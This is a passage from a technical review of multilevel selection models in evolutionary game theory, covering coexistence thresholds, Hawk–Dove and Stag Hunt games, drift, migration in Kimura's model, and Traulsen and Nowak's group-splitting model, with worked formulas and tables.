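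The most restrictive assumption is probably that groups never gain cooperators through drift, mutation or migration. In finite groups, chance can turn a group with fewer cooperators into one with more, and a later example shows that the average payoff can then exceed G(1). Cooney cites work by Fontanari and Serva, who kept random drift in their equation and found steady states with mixed groups when group reproduction favoured an even mixture. Cooney also cites Boza and Számadó's simulations of cooperation in animal groups, in which selection led to the optimal share of cooperators. The ceiling therefore applies to this class of equations and need not hold for group selection in general.

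Each group copies itself at a rate that depends only on its own composition, and the copy replaces a random group. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* examines whether the ceiling remains when groups compete in pairs. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) examines whether changing who interacts with whom inside groups can remove the ceiling.

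## Hawk–Dove and Stag Hunt games

The coexistence threshold and the payoff ceiling both rely on the assumption that defectors have the advantage in every mixed group. In other games, defectors have the advantage only in mixed groups with some compositions, or in no mixed groups. Changing T and S in the running example while keeping R = 2 and P = 0 gives an example of each kind.

| Game | Order of payoffs | T, R, P, S | π(x) | Where selection within a mixed group leads |
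|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3, 2, 0, −1 | 1 | All defectors |
| Hawk–Dove | T > R > S > P | 3, 2, 0, 1 | 2x − 1 | Half cooperators |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 1, 2, 0, −1 | 1 − 2x | Whichever type starts above one half |
| Prisoners' Delight | R > T > S > P | 1, 2, 0, 0.5 | −(1 + x)/2 | All cooperators |

The Hawk–Dove game describes contests over a resource. A hawk (the defector) takes everything from a dove, two doves share, and two hawks injure each other, which is the worst outcome for both. Each type therefore does better than the other when it is rare. In the Stag Hunt, catching a stag takes two hunters, but one can catch a hare alone, so each type does better than the other when it is common.

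### The mixed equilibrium in Hawk–Dove games

In a Hawk–Dove game the two types earn the same payoff at the composition

x_eq = (S − P)/[(S − P) + (T − R)].

Selection within groups moves every mixed group towards x_eq. In the example x_eq is 1/2. A group that starts with 99 per cent cooperators has 69 per cent after 5 units of time and 52 per cent after 10, while a group that starts with 1 per cent has 31 per cent and then 48 per cent. So cooperators and defectors coexist without any selection between groups. The remaining question is when selection between groups can raise cooperation above x_eq.

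Even weak selection between groups removes the groups below x_eq. Mixed groups rise towards x_eq without it. All-defector groups cannot rise, but they reproduce more slowly than groups at x_eq. If λ = 1 and half of the groups start with only defectors and the other half at x_eq, the all-defector groups fall to 1 per cent of the total after 3.1 units of time.

Raising cooperation above x_eq is harder, because groups at x_eq do fairly well. Since both types earn the same there, the group's average payoff equals a cooperator's payoff:

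G(x_eq) = x_eq R + (1 − x_eq)S.

This is a weighted average of R and S, and S is smaller than R, so G(x_eq) is always below G(1) = R. The difference is (1 − x_eq)(R − S). In the example, G(x_eq) is 1.5 and G(1) is 2.

### The Hawk–Dove threshold

The threshold again follows from comparing how fast different lines of groups multiply when copies replace no other groups. Groups at x_eq stay there and multiply at rate λG(x_eq). As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the descendants of groups near x = 1 multiply at rate λG(1) − θπ(1), here at any given composition between x_eq and 1. This rate is the larger of the two if λ exceeds

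λ* = θπ(1)/[G(1) − G(x_eq)].

Cooney and Mori obtain the same formula. They prove that below this value all groups end up at x_eq, and that above it the population approaches a steady state with more cooperation. The formula differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma threshold only in that G(x_eq) replaces G(0), because highly cooperative groups now have to outcompete groups at x_eq.

In the example, π(1) = 1 and G(1) − G(x_eq) = 0.5, so λ* = 2θ. Cooney had found this value in 2018 by solving the equation exactly for games that, like the example, have T = R + 1 and S = P + 1.

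For general payoffs, Cooney writes the threshold as

λ* = θ[(T − P)/(R − S) − 1].

The sucker's payoff S matters in these games, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table covers different values of S, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and θ = 1 fixed.

| S | x_eq | G(x_eq) | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 0.66 | 1.97 | 29 |
| Approaching 2 | approaches 0.67 | approaches 2 | grows without bound |

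A higher S raises x_eq by helping cooperators within their groups, but it also makes it harder for selection between groups to raise cooperation further. As S approaches R, a group at x_eq earns almost as much as an all-cooperator group, so selection between groups has almost no payoff difference to act on. As S falls to P, x_eq falls to 0 and the threshold becomes that of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is 0.5 here.

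If S is larger than R, groups at x_eq earn more than all-cooperator groups. Cooney calls such games anti-coordination games and proves that every initial population with positive tail exponents at both ends settles at x_eq, whatever λ is. With S = 4, for instance, selection within groups leads to 80 per cent cooperators and a payoff of 2.4, although groups with 70 per cent would earn 2.45. These groups have too many cooperators, and selection between groups cannot correct that either. Cooney doubts that "cooperation" is still the right word in this case.

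### Cooperation and payoff above the threshold

Above the threshold, the steady state lies entirely between x_eq and 1. In the example its density is proportional to

(2x − 1)^(λ − 2θ − 1) (1 − x)^(θ − 1) x^(θ − 1 − 2λ)

for x between 1/2 and 1, and zero below 1/2. Just above the threshold, most groups are close to x_eq. For θ = 1 and λ = 3, the density is proportional to x⁻⁶, which is 64 times as high at x = 1/2 as at x = 1.

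The average payoff is

Ḡ = G(1) − θπ(1)/λ = (λ*/λ)G(x_eq) + (1 − λ*/λ)G(1).

As λ increases beyond the threshold, the average payoff rises from G(x_eq) towards G(1). The first expression for it is the same as for the Prisoner's Dilemma and contains only T, R, θ and λ. Two games that differ only in S therefore have the same average payoff once λ exceeds both thresholds. Their amounts of cooperation can still differ, as they do for the donation game used throughout (S = −1) and the Hawk–Dove example (S = 1) when θ = 1.

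| λ | Donation game: cooperators | Donation game: average payoff | Hawk–Dove: cooperators | Hawk–Dove: average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.875 | 0.77 | 1.875 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 1.975 | 0.91 | 1.975 |

The Hawk–Dove game has more cooperators than the donation game when selection between groups is weak, because selection within groups maintains them, but fewer when selection between groups is strong. Mixed groups earn more in the Hawk–Dove game, so its population reaches the same average payoff with fewer cooperators.

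The payoff ceiling applies here too. With S = 1.5, groups with 90 per cent cooperators earn the most, 2.025, but as λ grows the population concentrates at 80 per cent cooperators, where groups earn 2, the same as all-cooperator groups. Simulations in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* suggest a similar limit for Hawk–Dove games when groups compete in pairs.

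Cooney and Mori's result is less complete for populations with no single tail exponent. Below the threshold calculated with the lower exponent, all groups end up at x_eq. Above the threshold calculated with the upper exponent, the share of cooperators repeatedly exceeds x_eq. In the example, exponents 1 and 2 give thresholds of 2 and 4, and the theorems do not establish what happens between them. The growth argument suggests that the lower exponent determines the outcome, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

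### Stag Hunt games

In the Stag Hunt, groups with a fraction of cooperators above x_eq move towards x = 1 and groups below it move towards x = 0, so all-cooperator and all-defector groups are both stable. In the example, if there is no selection between groups and they start evenly spread over all compositions, half become all-cooperator and half all-defector. Cooperators and defectors then coexist indefinitely, but in separate groups.

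Cooney and Mori prove that any positive amount of selection between groups (λ > 0) ends this coexistence and lets cooperators take over, provided that a positive share of groups starts above x_eq. All-cooperator groups multiply faster than all-defector groups by λ(R − P). Selection within groups now moves groups near x = 1 towards full cooperation, so the result does not depend on the tail exponent.

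In an earlier proof, Cooney considered the share of groups above any composition z greater than x_eq. Groups can cross z upwards but not downwards, and groups above z have a higher average payoff than the rest, so this share keeps rising. If it levelled off below 1, groups above some still higher composition would keep a fixed advantage over the groups left below z, and their share would grow exponentially until it exceeded 1, which is impossible. The proof required some groups to start arbitrarily close to x = 1 and the group payoff to increase with x above x_eq. Cooney and Mori need only G(0) < G(x_eq) < G(1), which holds in every Stag Hunt.

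Takeover can still be slow. With λ = 0.01 and equal numbers of both pure groups, all-cooperator groups take 230 units of time to reach 99 per cent. If w_I = 0.02, that corresponds to more than 11,000 offspring per individual. Over a much shorter period, the two kinds of group would appear to coexist with no obvious trend.

If no group starts above x_eq, groups below it lose cooperators as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same threshold argument applies with x_eq in place of x = 1. In the example, groups just below x_eq move away from it at rate 0.5, and G(x_eq) − G(0) is also 0.5. If the groups start evenly spread between 0 and 50 per cent cooperators, the tail exponent near x_eq is 1 and the threshold is λ* = 1. When λ is above this threshold, cooperators persist in mixed groups that all have less than 50 per cent cooperators. However, even a tiny share of groups above x_eq would eventually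 replace all the others.

Cooney's proof also shows that cooperators take over at any positive λ in two other coordination games, in which P is larger than both S and T.

### The Prisoners' Delight

In the Prisoners' Delight, cooperators outbreed defectors at every group composition, so selection within groups turns every mixed group into an all-cooperator group. Groups that start with no cooperators stay that way, so selection between groups is needed only to remove them. Any positive λ is enough to do this if the population contains some cooperators.

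Cooney and Mori prove this for any smooth rates with π(x) negative throughout and G(1) greater than G(0). Cooperators take over even if the group reproduction rate peaks at a mixed composition, because no group stays at that composition. This is the payoff ceiling again, but here selection within groups causes too much cooperation.

### Several kinds of group at once

Cooney and Mori derive the Hawk–Dove and Stag Hunt results from a more general theorem about a population with several kinds of group. Each kind j has its own individual advantage πⱼ(x) and group reproduction rate Gⱼ(x). When a group reproduces, its copy is of the same kind and replaces a random group of any kind.

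The kinds affect one another only through these replacements, which remove groups of every kind at the same rate and so do not change the ratios between kinds. Apart from them, kind j multiplies in the long run at its own principal growth rate rⱼ:

| Selection within groups of kind j | Growth rate rⱼ |
|---|---|
| Favours cooperators at every composition | λGⱼ(1) |
| Favours defectors at every composition, λ above the threshold for kind j | λGⱼ(1) − θⱼπⱼ(1) |
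| Favours defectors at every composition, λ below that threshold | λGⱼ(0) |

If one kind has a higher growth rate than all the others, it takes over, because every other kind shrinks exponentially relative to it. Its initial share affects only how long this takes. Within the winning kind, the distribution of compositions approaches the same steady state as if the other kinds had never existed.

To apply this to a Hawk–Dove game, Cooney and Mori divide the groups at x_eq and treat the two parts as different kinds. No group ever crosses x_eq, so the division is permanent. They then rescale each part so that its compositions again run from 0 to 1. For groups above x_eq the new composition is

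X = (x − x_eq)/(1 − x_eq).

In the example, X = 2x − 1, and the individual advantage in terms of X is (1 + X)/2, which is positive everywhere. The upper part therefore behaves like a Prisoner's Dilemma in which groups at x_eq replace all-defector groups. Its group reproduction rate rises from 1.5 at X = 0 to 2 at X = 1, which again gives the threshold 2θ. The lower part behaves like a Prisoners' Delight with growth rate λG(x_eq), because selection within groups raises cooperation up to x_eq.

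Above the Hawk–Dove threshold, the upper part has the higher growth rate and takes over. Below it, both parts grow at rate λG(x_eq), so the theorem does not apply, but a separate argument shows that all groups converge to x_eq. In a Stag Hunt, the upper part behaves like a Prisoners' Delight. It grows at rate λG(1) and the lower part at a rate of at most λG(x_eq), so the upper part always takes over.

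### Groups that play different games

The theorem also applies when the kinds are groups that play different games. Suppose some groups play the running donation game, with b = 3 and c = 1, and others play one with b = 5 and c = 2. All-cooperator groups earn 2 in the first game and 3 in the second, but defectors have an advantage of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. For θ = 1 in both kinds, the growth rates are:

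| λ | Groups with b = 3, c = 1 | Groups with b = 5, c = 2 | Game that takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | First |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | First |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Second |

When selection between groups is fairly weak, the game with the smaller temptation wins, even though the other offers more to groups that cooperate fully. Dividing a kind's growth rate by λ gives the long-run average payoff it would reach alone. Selection between groups thus favours the game with the highest average payoff given the existing conflict within groups, even if another game has a better best possible outcome.

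The outcome depends on the initial populations as well as the games. If highly cooperative groups are initially scarcer among those playing the second game, so that θ = 2 for these groups, their growth rate at λ = 2 is 2 instead of 4, and the groups playing the first game take over.

Two games can also coexist. Suppose some groups play the donation game with S = −1 and others play the Hawk–Dove game with S = 1, both with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and θ = 1. For λ below 2, groups playing Hawk–Dove multiply faster and take over. For λ above 2, both kinds of group multiply at rate 2λ − 1, so their ratio approaches a constant.

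## Whether coexistence lasts in finite groups and populations

All the coexistence results so far apply to infinitely many groups of infinite size. In a finite population without mutation, one type eventually takes over, whatever λ is. Chance can remove either type from any mixed group, so sooner or later all groups are pure at the same time. Copying then replaces one kind of pure group with the other until only one kind is left.

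### How long the Beta distributions last

Luo and Mattingly sketch an argument, but do not prove, that both types can still survive for a long time. Suppose that the groups' initial compositions are drawn independently from one of the Beta distributions and rounded to values k/n with k between 1 and n − 1. If m and n are large, the average composition stays close to the mean of that distribution. Each group then behaves almost as if it were alone in a constant environment, and for such a group the rounded Beta distribution is nearly a steady state. The error goes to zero as m and n go to infinity, so the expected time the population stays near the Beta distribution should go to infinity.

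They do not estimate how fast this time grows. A rough calculation made here, for an even initial spread with λ = 2 and s = 0.02, suggests that it grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. The most cooperative of m groups starts about 1/m below x = 1. If the groups are so large that drift hardly matters, cooperation collapses after about ln m units of time, as it did in the even spread without its most cooperative groups. That is 6.9 units for a thousand groups and 13.8 for a million, or about 350 and 700 offspring per individual.

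Drift can prevent this collapse, but coexistence then ends with the loss of defectors instead. In groups of 10,000, the fixation formula for a single group implies that about one group in 200 loses all its defectors by chance, which makes about five in a population of a thousand groups. These groups then multiply by a factor of e per unit of time relative to the average group. Unless they die out by chance while they are few, they make up much of the population after about five units of time.

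Velleret's *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* proves that, for any fixed m and n, if both types are still present after a long time, the probabilities of the population's possible states settle into a single pattern, called the quasi-stationary distribution. From then on, the chance that one type takes over is the same in every unit of time. But the proof does not show how this chance depends on m, n or the strength of selection, so on its own it can't show whether coexistence lasts ten generations or ten million.

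### The order of limits

Luo and Mattingly's convergence theorem holds as m and n go to infinity in any order, but only up to a fixed time. If we follow the population indefinitely, the eventual outcome depends on which of them is infinite. The table shows this outcome in Luo's model for an even initial spread and λ = 2.

| Number of groups | Size of groups | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | One type takes over, and chance affects which |
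| Finite | Infinite | Defectors take over |
| Infinite | Finite | Cooperators take over |
| Infinite | Infinite | Both types coexist, with 50 per cent cooperators |

Cooney notes that the second row has only m separate groups, each infinitely large. None starts arbitrarily close to x = 1, so cooperation collapses as before.

In the third row, all-cooperator groups take over for any positive λ, whatever the tail exponent θ, if they copy themselves fastest and some groups contain cooperators at the start. An infinitely large group near x = 1 always has some defectors, and they multiply. In a group of 100, the most cooperative mixed composition is x = 0.99, and the single defector in such a group often dies out by chance. The group then consists only of cooperators, so selection within it can no longer reduce cooperation. Mixed groups copy themselves more slowly, and their number also falls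 as some of them become pure.

This result depends as heavily on there being infinitely many groups as Luo's threshold does on the groups being infinitely large. Suppose that every group starts with equal numbers of both types and defectors have a relative fitness of 1.1. Cooperators take over about 0.8 per cent of groups of 100, but only one in 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 1,000. With wr = 0.04, all-cooperator groups of 1,000 would need about 1,200 units of time to become as common as all-defector groups. Although an infinite population contains such groups from early on, a real population would almost certainly never contain one.

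Velleret simulated an equation with infinitely many groups and weak drift inside them (ns was in the thousands). Defectors first took over nearly all groups, and all-cooperator groups became dominant only later. Velleret then set the share of groups at any composition to zero whenever it fell below a cutoff. This delayed or prevented the cooperators' takeover, in some cases with a cutoff as low as 10⁻²⁰. With stronger drift (ns = 500) and λ = 1, the takeover was much less sensitive to the cutoff. So drift can plausibly help cooperators in real populations, but only if groups are small enough for it to produce all-cooperator groups in noticeable numbers.

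### Groups of two

The payoff ceiling can also fail to hold when groups are finite. The simplest example, worked out here from the rates of the process, has infinitely many groups of two individuals, with s = 0.2. In a mixed group, the defector reproduces at rate 1.2 and its offspring replaces the cooperator half the time, so the group becomes all-defector at rate 0.6. It becomes all-cooperator at rate 0.5.

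Suppose that groups with zero, one and two cooperators copy themselves at rates 0, 4 and 2 above a common baseline, which makes mixed groups the most productive. If Ḡ is the average of these rates over all groups, the shares of the three kinds of group change as follows:

df₀/dt = 0.6f₁ − Ḡf₀

df₁/dt = (4 − 1.1 − Ḡ)f₁

df₂/dt = 0.5f₁ + (2 − Ḡ)f₂

In a steady state with mixed groups, the second equation requires Ḡ = 2.9. The other two give f₀ = 0.6f₁/2.9 and f₂ = 0.5f₁/0.9. Since the shares add up to 1, f₀ is about 0.12, f₁ about 0.57 and f₂ about 0.32. Cooperators make up 60 per cent of the population, and any population with some mixed groups approaches this state.

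The average copying rate of 2.9 is above the all-cooperator rate of 2. This is impossible in infinitely large groups, because no group stays at a productive mixed composition. A mixed group of two, however, keeps its one cooperator until one member's offspring replaces the other. Because mixed groups copy themselves at rate 4 and become pure at rate 1.1, their lines can continue indefinitely without new mixed groups arising from more cooperative ones.

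Mixed groups have to copy themselves fast enough to replace those that become pure. If they copied themselves at rate 3 instead of 4, their number would grow at rate 1.9 after these losses. All-cooperator groups would then take over, even though mixed groups would still be the most productive.

With a finite number of groups, this kind of coexistence should last much longer than the coexistence described by a Beta distribution in Luo's model. When mixed groups become rare, the average copying rate falls to 2 or less, but mixed groups multiply at rate 2.9, so they recover. Only a very unlikely series of chance losses eliminates them all, and the expected wait for one typically grows exponentially with the number of groups. Velleret also conjectures that this kind of coexistence is very stable in large finite populations.

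### Drift in larger groups

Larger mixed groups can have many compositions, and drift moves them between these. For infinitely many groups without mutation or migration, Velleret proves that the outcome depends on three long-run growth rates. Two are the copying rates of all-cooperator and all-defector groups. The third is the growth rate of mixed groups, after subtracting those that become pure. This rate is well defined because the compositions of the mixed groups also settle into a quasi-stationary distribution, whatever their initial compositions. In the example with groups of two, the three rates were 2, 0 and 2.9.

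| Fastest growth rate | Long-run outcome | Effect of the initial population |
|---|---|---|
| All-cooperator groups | Cooperators take over | None, if some groups contain cooperators |
| Mixed groups | Mixed groups and both kinds of pure group coexist | None, if some groups are mixed |
| Both kinds of pure group, equally | Only pure groups remain, of both kinds | Determines the share of each kind |

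The second and third rows both count as coexistence, but in the third, cooperators and defectors never share a group. If mixed groups grow at exactly the same rate as all-cooperator groups, and all-defector groups grow more slowly, cooperators still take over. However, the share of groups containing defectors then falls only as 1/t.

Mixed groups are most likely to grow fastest when a few cooperators are enough to help their group. In a model with separate generations, *The selection of altruistic behaviour* finds that mixed groups of altruists and egoists persist in this case alongside pure groups of each kind.

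*Solvable model for template coexistence in protocells* (Fontanari and Serva, 2012) calculates exactly when mixed groups persist in one such case. The groups are early cell-like compartments, and the individuals are two types of self-replicating molecule, both of which a compartment needs. A compartment copies itself at rate ax(1 − x), where a measures how strongly selection between compartments favours mixtures. One type replicates more slowly, with a disadvantage s. All n molecules in a compartment reproduce together each generation, as in the Wright–Fisher model, a standard alternative to the Moran process.

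At the threshold for persistence, mixed groups multiply exactly as fast as pure ones, which here means at rate zero. The function u(x) = x(1 − x)f(x) must then satisfy

u″ + 2ns u′ + 2na u = 0.

Writing u = e^(−nsx)ψ removes the middle term and leaves ψ″ + (2na − n²s²)ψ = 0. The function ψ has to be zero at x = 0 and x = 1, since otherwise the area under f would be infinite, and it has to be positive in between. Only multiples of sin(πx) meet both conditions, and they solve the equation only if the coefficient equals π². Mixed groups therefore persist if

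2na > π² + n²s².

Because n appears on both sides, this condition holds only for a limited range of group sizes. For a = 0.05 and s = 0.005, it holds for n between about 101 and 3,900. In smaller groups drift eliminates one type too quickly, and in larger ones the faster type takes over too reliably. If a is less than πs, no group size satisfies the condition. The upper limit is consistent with the earlier result that, in infinitely large groups, even the strongest selection between groups cannot preserve mixtures if both kinds of pure group do equally well. *Template coexistence in prebiotic vesicle models* also reports that the types coexist only within a certain range of group sizes, and not at all if molecules reproduce much faster than groups do.

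Outside this range, only pure groups remain, and the share of each type depends on the initial population. For example, if every group starts evenly mixed, with n = 100 and s = 0.005, the slower type ends up with 38 per cent of the groups.

### Migration and Kimura's model

All the models so far keep groups isolated, so a pure group stays pure until another group's copy replaces it. In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed a diffusion model of group selection that includes drift, migration and mutation. Fontanari and Serva (2013), in *Nonlinear group survival in Kimura's model for the evolution of altruism*, study it without mutation. In every generation, migrants replace a fraction μ of each group's members, and the share of cooperators among the migrants equals the population average x̄. With the symbols used here, the equation is

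∂f/∂t = (1/2n) ∂²/∂x² [x(1 − x)f] + ∂/∂x [(sx(1 − x) + μ(x − x̄))f] + [G(x) − Ḡ]f.

The drift term contains 1/(2n) instead of 1/n because Wright–Fisher reproduction causes half as much random change per generation as the Moran process. Migration reduces the differences between groups by moving each one towards the average composition, and it brings defectors back into all-cooperator groups.

Kimura assumed that G(x) = gx, where g is the advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group. In this case cooperators take over if

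g/s > 2nμ

and defectors take over if g/s is smaller than 2nμ. The ratio g/s is Luo's relative selection strength λ, and nμ is the number of migrants that a group receives per generation. With one migrant per generation, selection between groups must be more than twice as strong as selection within them. With one migrant every ten generations, a fifth as strong is enough. Without migration there is no threshold, as in the argument about all-cooperator groups above.

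To prove this, Fontanari and Serva follow the average of e^(gx/μ) over all groups. They chose the exponent g/μ so that the effects of migration and selection between groups cancel exactly in the rate of change, which leaves

d⟨e^(gx/μ)⟩/dt = (g/μ)[g/(2nμ) − s] × ⟨x(1 − x)e^(gx/μ)⟩.

The last factor is positive as long as any groups are mixed. The average therefore rises until all groups are at x = 1 if g exceeds 2nμs, and falls until all groups are at x = 0 if g is smaller than 2nμs. The outcome is the same for any initial population that contains both types.

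Coexistence is possible only if g is exactly 2nμs. The population then approaches a Beta distribution whose mean depends on the initial population. Luo's equation has the same distributions, but at every λ rather than only at λ = 2nμ. Migration thus removes the dependence on the initial population found in Luo's model, and nearly all the coexistence.

Kimura's analysis relied on a small mutation rate in both directions, which guarantees a steady state with both types for all values of the other parameters. But coexistence then means little more than that mutation keeps reintroducing the losing type. *A scaling law of multilevel evolution* points out that Kimura also derived the balance between selection within and between groups from a weak-selection approximation, which assumes that the steady state has the same share of altruists as it would without selection. The proof without mutation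 does not need this assumption.

Ogura and Shimakura (1987), in *Asymptotic Properties for Kimura's Diffusion Model with Altruistic Allele*, gave a rigorous treatment of Kimura's model for organisms that carry two copies of each gene. Its steady states fall into seven cases, depending on the parameters. In three of them, every steady state consists of a single type. In the other four, there are one or infinitely many steady states with both types. Under a mild assumption, Ogura and Shimakura prove that every initial population approaches one of the steady states. They also confirm Kimura's criterion, according to which the sign of g/μ − 4ns shows which type predominates. (It contains 4n instead of 2n because each individual has two gene copies.)

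### When group success is not linear

A curved group reproduction rate can make coexistence possible under a range of conditions, even with migration. Fontanari and Serva add a term to Kimura's rate:

G(x) = gx + ax(1 − x).

If a is positive, the first few cooperators help the group most. When n = 100, g = 0.005, μ = 0.005 and a = 0.0025, each group receives one migrant every two generations, and both types coexist if s is between about 0.0041 and 0.0058, whatever the initial population. Cooperators take over if s is smaller, and defectors take over if it is larger. At s = 0.005, cooperators make up about 45 per cent of the population. If a = 0 instead, the two types coexist only at s = 0.005.

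If a is negative, cooperators help mainly in groups that already have many of them. Coexistence is then impossible, and for some values of s either type can take over, depending on the initial population. Fontanari and Serva prove this only for weak selection at both levels. They conjecture that the outcome depends on the initial population over the same range of s that allows coexistence when a is positive and of the same size. So migration does not always remove the dependence on initial conditions.

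Both types can also coexist when the rate jumps upwards once half of a group's members cooperate. But as s increases, the overall share of cooperators then drops suddenly to zero at a critical value of s instead of declining gradually. Even a population made up only of pure groups can reach coexistence, because migrants turn pure groups into mixed ones.

Migration has a more complicated effect when mixed groups are the most productive. In *Effect of migration in a diffusion model for template coexistence in protocells*, Fontanari and Serva (2014) add migration to their model of cell-like compartments. With n = 100 and s = 0.005, mixed groups persist without migration only if a exceeds about 0.051. Even arbitrarily little migration lowers this threshold to about 0.01, because migrants bring the missing type back into pure groups. More migration raises it again, and beyond a critical rate the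 faster type takes over every group. In this model the final state no longer depends on the initial population. However, most groups may still consist almost entirely of one type if they receive fewer than one migrant every two generations.

### Randomness at both levels

With infinitely many groups, chance affects the composition of each group but not which groups are copied. A second limit theorem of Luo and Mattingly keeps the randomness at both levels. They let selection weaken as the population grows, with s = σ/n and r = ρ/m for fixed σ and ρ. They also let n/m approach a constant κ and speed up time by a factor of n. (They write θ for κ, but it is unrelated to the tail exponent.) The limit is a Fleming–Viot process, a process from population genetics in which an entire probability distribution, here the distribution of group compositions, changes at random.

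Under this scaling, drift within groups has a coefficient of 1 in the faster time, instead of 1/n. Selection within groups has strength sn = σ, and selection between groups has strength wrn = wκρ. The random copying of groups makes the average of any function g(x) over all groups fluctuate, with a variance per unit of time equal to 2wκ times the variance of g among the groups. All four effects therefore remain comparable in size however large the population becomes.

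There is still no mutation, so one type can take over. Drift stops only when all groups are pure, and random copying stops having an effect only when all groups have the same composition. Velleret expects one type to take over eventually, as in the finite process, but does not prove it because the proof "seems too technical for now".

Without selection, an evenly mixed group becomes pure after about 0.7n units of the original time on average, and all groups descend from a single one after about m/w units. With n = m = 100 and w = 0.1, these times are about 70 and 1,000 units. In this case, the chance that cooperators eventually take over equals their initial share of the whole population. Coexistence in this limit is therefore temporary, and no single steady distribution describes it.

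### Which type is more likely to take over

In *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, Cooney, Levin, Mori and Plotkin compare two fixation probabilities in a finite population. A single cooperator's type takes over a population of defectors with probability p_C, and a single defector's type takes over a population of cooperators with probability p_D. They assume that every group consists of a single type by the time groups compete, so a mutant's type must first take over its own group, and copies of that group must then replace all the others.

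Fitness is an exponential function of payoff at both levels, with intensity w_I for individuals and w_G for groups. For simplicity, individuals also play against themselves. At each stage, the ratio of the two fixation probabilities is the product of the fitness ratios over all mixed states. There are n − 1 such states within a group and m − 1 among groups, which gives

p_C/p_D = exp[w_G(m − 1)(R − P) − w_I(n − 1)(T + P − R − S)/2].

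(The published formula has m − 2 instead of m − 1, although the product has m − 1 factors.) Cooperators are thus more likely than defectors to take over from a single mutant if w_G/w_I is greater than

W* = [(n − 1)/(m − 1)] × (T + P − R − S)/[2(R − P)].

For the donation game, W* is [(n − 1)/(m − 1)] × c/(b − c). When there are as many groups as individuals per group, W* equals the coexistence threshold λ* for θ = 1, which is 0.5 in the running example. In the same example, W* is about 0.05 for 100 groups of ten and 5.5 for ten groups of 100, because selection at each level acts over more steps when there are more competitors at that level.

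The two thresholds also differ for other games. If the sucker's payoff falls from −1 to −3, W* doubles, but λ* does not change. W* depends on the sucker's payoff because a single cooperator's descendants must pass through every composition to take over a group, including those in which they are surrounded by defectors. However, both thresholds go to infinity as R approaches P.

The table gives the probabilities for the running example with ten groups of ten. The intensity w_I is 0.095, so defectors have a relative fitness of 1.1 within groups. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage would take over with probability 0.01.

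| w_G/w_I | Single cooperator takes over | Single defector takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0063 | 0.0148 |
| 0.5 | 0.0093 | 0.0093 |
| 1 | 0.0128 | 0.0054 |

At the threshold of 0.5 the two probabilities are equal, but both are below 0.01. Passing W* therefore doesn't guarantee that selection helps a cooperator more than pure chance would.

If cooperators and defectors can each mutate into the other, a finite population can't stay all one type forever, and its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on how it started. If both kinds of mutation are equally common, and so rare that each mutant's descendants either take over or die out before the next mutant appears, the population alternates between all cooperators and all defectors. For w_G/w_I = 1, it consists only of cooperators about 70 per cent of the time, so the average share of cooperators over time is also about 70 per cent, even though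 the two types are hardly ever present together.

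## Group splitting, takeover by one type and the kin selection dispute

In the two-level Moran process, groups copy themselves at a rate set separately from the rate of individual births. In the model Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak proposed in 2006, only individuals reproduce, and a group splits when it becomes too large, so there is no separate rate for groups. The model gives a simple condition under which selection favours cooperators, and it started a dispute about whether group selection is anything other than kin selection.

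### Groups that grow and split

The population has m groups of up to n individuals, who play the donation game within their group. Each step has the following rules:

- One individual from the whole population reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, 1 − w + w × payoff. (Here w is again the intensity of selection.)
- The offspring joins its parent's group.
- If the group now has more than n members, it splits with probability q. Its members go at random into two new groups, and a random group disappears.
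- If the group is too large but does not split, a random member dies.

Members of cooperative groups earn more and reproduce faster, so these groups exceed the size limit and split more often. Selection between groups therefore results entirely from individual reproduction.

Traulsen and Nowak assume that selection is weak (w is small) and that splits are rare. Nearly all groups therefore have n members of a single type when a split occurs. A mutant's type must first take over its own group and then all the others, as in the process where whole groups copy themselves.

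Inside a group, a defector earns c + b/(n − 1) more than a cooperator at every composition. There are n − 1 mixed compositions to pass through, so for small w the ratio of a single cooperator's chance to a single defector's chance is about

1 − w[(n − 1)c + b].

Among pure groups, each cooperator earns b − c and each defector earns nothing, so all-cooperator groups split more often by a factor of about 1 + w(b − c). With m − 1 mixed states to pass through, the corresponding ratio for groups is about

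1 + w(m − 1)(b − c).

The product of the two ratios exceeds 1 if (m − 1)(b − c) is larger than (n − 1)c + b, which rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). When there are many groups, this is close to Traulsen and Nowak's well-known condition:

b/c > 1 + n/m.

For n = 10 and m = 20, the benefit must be more than 1.5 times the cost, or 1.56 times by the more exact formula. In the running example (b = 3, c = 1) with w = 0.01, a single cooperator takes over the population with probability 0.0057 and a single defector with probability 0.0044, compared with 0.005 for a neutral mutant.

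The splitting probability q does not appear in the condition. Rarer splits slow the competition between groups but favour neither type. The condition is almost the same as the one for the process in which whole groups copy themselves. If the intensity of selection is equal at both levels, the threshold W* derived for that process becomes b/c > 1 + (n − 1)/(m − 1).

This condition only compares the chances that a rare mutant of each type will take over. It is not a threshold for coexistence, because one type always takes over in Traulsen and Nowak's model. Even in the example that favours cooperators, more than 99 per cent of single cooperators fail to take over.

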